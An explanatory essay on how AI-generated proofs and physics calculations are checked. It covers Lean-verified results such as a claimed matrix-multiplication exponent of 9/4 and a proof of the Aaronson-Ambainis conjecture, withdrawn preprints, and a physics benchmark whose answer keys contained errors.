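A single example can disprove a general claim, but most theorems need a long argument. The obvious method of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* matrices, which are square tables of numbers, takes about *n*³ operations. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81, and later researchers brought the exponent down to about 2.371. The exponent can't be lower than 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson recalls in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that the true exponent was 2.

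On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. Doubling the size of large matrices therefore increases the work of multiplying them about 4.8-fold, compared with fourfold if the exponent were 2.

Half of this result, which OpenAI had published in October, says that methods with exponents as close to 9/4 as you like exist. People can check a claim like this by following a recipe. OpenAI's proof didn't supply one, but Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, had constructed explicit methods by the end of the month. His starting point is a trick, generalised from OpenAI's proof, in which *c* multiplications of polynomials do the work of *c* + 2, at the cost of slightly longer inputs. By repeating and combining it, he can reach any exponent above

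(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(*c* − 1)) / log(1 + 2/*c*)

With *c* = 10 this is about 2.367, already below the old record. With *c* = 100 it is about 2.261, and it approaches 9/4 as *c* grows.

The November half of the claim is that no method can do better, including methods nobody has thought of yet, so presenting a particular method cannot prove it. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 111 pages and draws on other new manuscripts. The proof shows that a faster method could be used to shrink certain computing networks repeatedly until they were smaller than another theorem allows. Few people could judge such an argument by reading it, and those who could would need a long time.

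### What Lean checks and what people must check

OpenAI therefore also supplied a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A human referee may skim a step that looks routine or trust an earlier paper, but Lean accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from what came before, and a complete Lean proof must include everything it depends on. A second program, Comparator, checks that the proof establishes exactly the intended statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Without the check on axioms, someone could add the hard part of the argument as an extra axiom, and every remaining step would still be valid.

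People still have to read the statement. Maier found the statement of the matrix result short and readable. It describes programs that may add, subtract and multiply, counts each operation as one unit, and requires the output to equal the matrix product exactly. It then defines the exponent and gives its value as 9/4.

A small mistake in these definitions could have changed the question. Strassen's method relies on subtraction. If the definitions had accidentally ruled out subtraction and negative numbers, the exponent would have been 3, and a correct proof of that would not have applied to ordinary matrix multiplication.

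Maier did find that the manuscript allows division, while the formal Lean statement doesn't. This hardly matters for the exponent, since Strassen showed in 1973 that programs over infinite fields (number systems such as the real numbers) can avoid division without changing the exponent. It matters more for the manuscript's exact bound, under which multiplying two 100-by-100 matrices takes at least 15,812 multiplications or divisions. The Lean statement doesn't cover that number, so anyone who relies on it is trusting the manuscript.

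The AI that finds a proof often writes the formal version too. In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the model that found the arguments also translated them into Lean. This doesn't weaken the check on the steps, since Lean applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof. But a model that has misunderstood the problem may repeat the mistake in the formal statement, so someone else should compare that statement with the original problem.

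Reading a page of definitions is far less work than refereeing 111 pages of proof, but it still takes skill. The reader has to know that leaving out division is nearly harmless, while leaving out subtraction would be fatal.

Many AI proofs have no formal version. When OpenAI published its attempts at ten research problems in February 2026, it acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that it was hard to tell without expert review whether such proofs were correct. In October the company released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction used in the other two.

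None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. About 42% of the release did, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of a report in The Verge. The three withdrawals are less than 1% of the roughly 420 manuscripts without one, but this is weak evidence of the real error rate, because nobody could have read most of them carefully in a day.

### A correct proof that read like a bad one

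One manuscript in the October release proved the Unique Games Conjecture. It implies that, for many optimisation problems, finding an approximate solution even slightly better than a standard method's is as hard as the hardest problems in NP. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for many years. Her husband published her first reactions on his blog in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026).

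She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI's help. Its citations were often irrelevant, and it used earlier results without discussing why they applied, even though other known results seemed to show that they couldn't. She asked OpenAI's model Astra what one central component was supposed to achieve, and it pieced the answer together from claims scattered through the paper.

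The mathematical design was as unfamiliar as the writing. Proofs in this area often use a code, a way of spreading information out so that a few spot checks reveal whether someone has tampered with it. Moshkovitz knew the standard codes, but the code in this proof was new to her, and she called it "alien craziness". She suspected that a proof using a more natural code might also exist.

Irrelevant citations and unexplained steps would be good reasons to suspect a proof written by a person, because someone who understands a proof can usually explain it. Here they were signs of bad writing in a proof that Lean had accepted. Moshkovitz didn't say that the proof was wrong, so this isn't a false alarm. But a referee who had only the manuscript and relied on these signs might well have rejected it.

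One expert wrote these messages on the evening of the release, so we can't tell from them how often experts would misjudge such proofs. They do show that a formal check can keep people from rejecting a sound but strange result because it doesn't look like good work to them.

### Knowing that a theorem is true without knowing why

In the late 2000s, Aaronson and Andris Ambainis made a conjecture about when quantum computers are much faster than ordinary ones. The best-known quantum speedups depend on a hidden pattern in the input, which random inputs almost never contain. The conjecture implied that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random inputs with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

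PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026) explains the mathematics with a dial wired to on-off switches. The switches are the bits of the input, and the dial shows the probability that the quantum computer answers yes. A bit's influence measures how much flipping it moves the dial, and is the average of the squared change. In one of the company's examples, the dial shows

0.1 + 0.5*x*₄ + 0.2*x*₁*x*₂ + 0.1*x*₃

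where each *x* is 0 or 1. Flipping the fourth bit always moves the dial by 0.5, so its influence is 0.25. The third bit has an influence of only 0.01. The conjecture says that if the dial varies appreciably and the formula isn't too complicated, at least one bit must have a substantial influence, however many bits there are. An ordinary computer can then read that bit, look for the next influential one, and continue until the dial is nearly fixed.

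In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. They later withdrew it because another mathematician, Paata Ivanishvili, had examined one of its lemmas and found what looked like a fatal flaw, according to an update to Scott Aaronson's blog post *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*.

In November 2026 the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its research system, running a non-public Anthropic model, had proved the conjecture. The system had a complete proof on the third day of the run, and Lean accepted it. Lean would have stopped at a gap like the one in the 2019 proof, even if no expert had thought to look there.

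Aaronson believed the new AI proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture before he understood it, because it had a Lean certificate and experts had gone through it and understood it (Aaronson, 2026, *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*). The experts were Guy Blanc, Jordan Docter, Carmen Strassle and Li-Yang Tan, who had proved a special case in August and were soon writing a shorter exposition. Aaronson added that he was no longer an expert on his own conjecture.

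Given the formal proof, their reading added little reason to believe the theorem, but it helped other people learn why it is true and use its methods elsewhere. Understanding the argument behind the October matrix result was also useful. Maier reports that Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that this kind of argument could never give an exponent below 9/4. They could find this limit only because they understood how the method worked.

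A certificate also doesn't prevent people from misreading a theorem. After PSI's announcement, a computer scientist told his many followers on X that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of speedup, which he and Ambainis had already conjectured didn't exist. The theorem doesn't affect the quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers, for instance, because that algorithm exploits a repeating pattern.

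By late November, Aaronson assumed that any proof published by OpenAI or Anthropic was correct unless he heard otherwise, though he expected that understanding the proofs might take years. This assumption is safe for proofs with a Lean certificate, but for others it relies on the companies' track record, and the three withdrawn manuscripts are a reason to be more careful.

### When the answer key was wrong

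Physicists rarely have anything like a Lean proof. A calculation in theoretical physics usually ends in a formula or a number, and often the only thorough way to check it is to do it again. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in different fields and gave them to five AI agents. One problem was to calculate how fast hypothetical particles called axions would turn into light inside a solid. Another was about black holes, and a physicist who had co-written the paper it was based on needed about a day to solve it. The researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days.

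To make grading automatic, the researchers asked for numbers that nobody could plausibly guess, and compared the agents' answers with the specialists'. At first, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, seemed to have got several problems wrong that it had in fact solved. When the researchers looked more closely and consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. The specialists corrected their work, and Astra's answer was right in each case. Its final score was 49 out of 50.

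When Astra and a specialist disagreed, the specialist was usually wrong, even though the specialists were leading physicists working on problems they had chosen themselves. A reviewer who flagged every answer that differed from the specialist's would have caught one error and raised several false alarms.

If two people independently calculate a number that can't be guessed and get the same result, it is almost certainly right. Agreement is weaker evidence for a corrected answer if the specialist already knew Astra's answer and kept looking for mistakes until the two matched. A second specialist who hadn't seen either answer would provide a stronger check, but might need several days for each problem.

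Errors in an answer key limit what a test can measure. If four of 50 reference answers were wrong, a perfect system would score 92%, and a system that made the same four mistakes as the specialists would score 100%. As systems improve, errors in the key account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. Rechecking only the disagreements removes some of the key's errors, but it can't reveal a mistake that the specialist and the system both made.

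Other physics tests may have this problem. Chandra and colleagues' agents scored higher than agents have on some earlier tests, even though the new problems seemed harder to the researchers. The researchers mention recent work suggesting that some of those earlier tests had inaccurate grading, but they don't claim that this explains the higher scores.

The wording of some problems also caused trouble. After the final runs, the researchers noticed that two problems did not fully specify which conventions to use, so they accepted answers based on any convention the agents had chosen. Astra's one remaining failure was on a problem that asked for an equation to produce a given curve. None of the agents solved it, and the researchers say the intended solution involved some play on the terms of the question.

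Some of the agents' real mistakes were easier to spot than others. In the black-hole problem, two of the weaker agents copied formulas for five dimensions into a question about four, which the researchers thought an expert would notice. Claude Opus 5.5, which came second with 46 correct answers, made subtler errors. In one case, it used starting values from a relevant paper instead of the ones the problem specified. Each agent attempted each problem only once with web access, so these are only a few examples, but they suggest that as systems improve, the remaining errors may be harder for experts to see.

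### Why these cases are unusually favourable

Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof to a degree that few other fields match. Chandra and colleagues came closest to that standard by accepting only problems whose answers are easy to verify. This excluded much of physics, including deciding which questions are worth asking and which theory to use. A correct calculation can still rest on a theory that doesn't describe nature, and only an experiment can show that.

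Most of these cases are also successes that somebody chose to publish. Alpöge announced a map that worked, and a map that failed the same quick check would never have become news. Companies have little reason to publish proofs that Lean rejected. The October release is a partial exception, because it included hundreds of results without formal proofs, and some of them soon needed correcting. The physics test is another, because the researchers reported every agent's failures. But nobody measured in either case how often experts could tell the sound results from the faulty ones before seeing the result of a proof checker or a second calculation.
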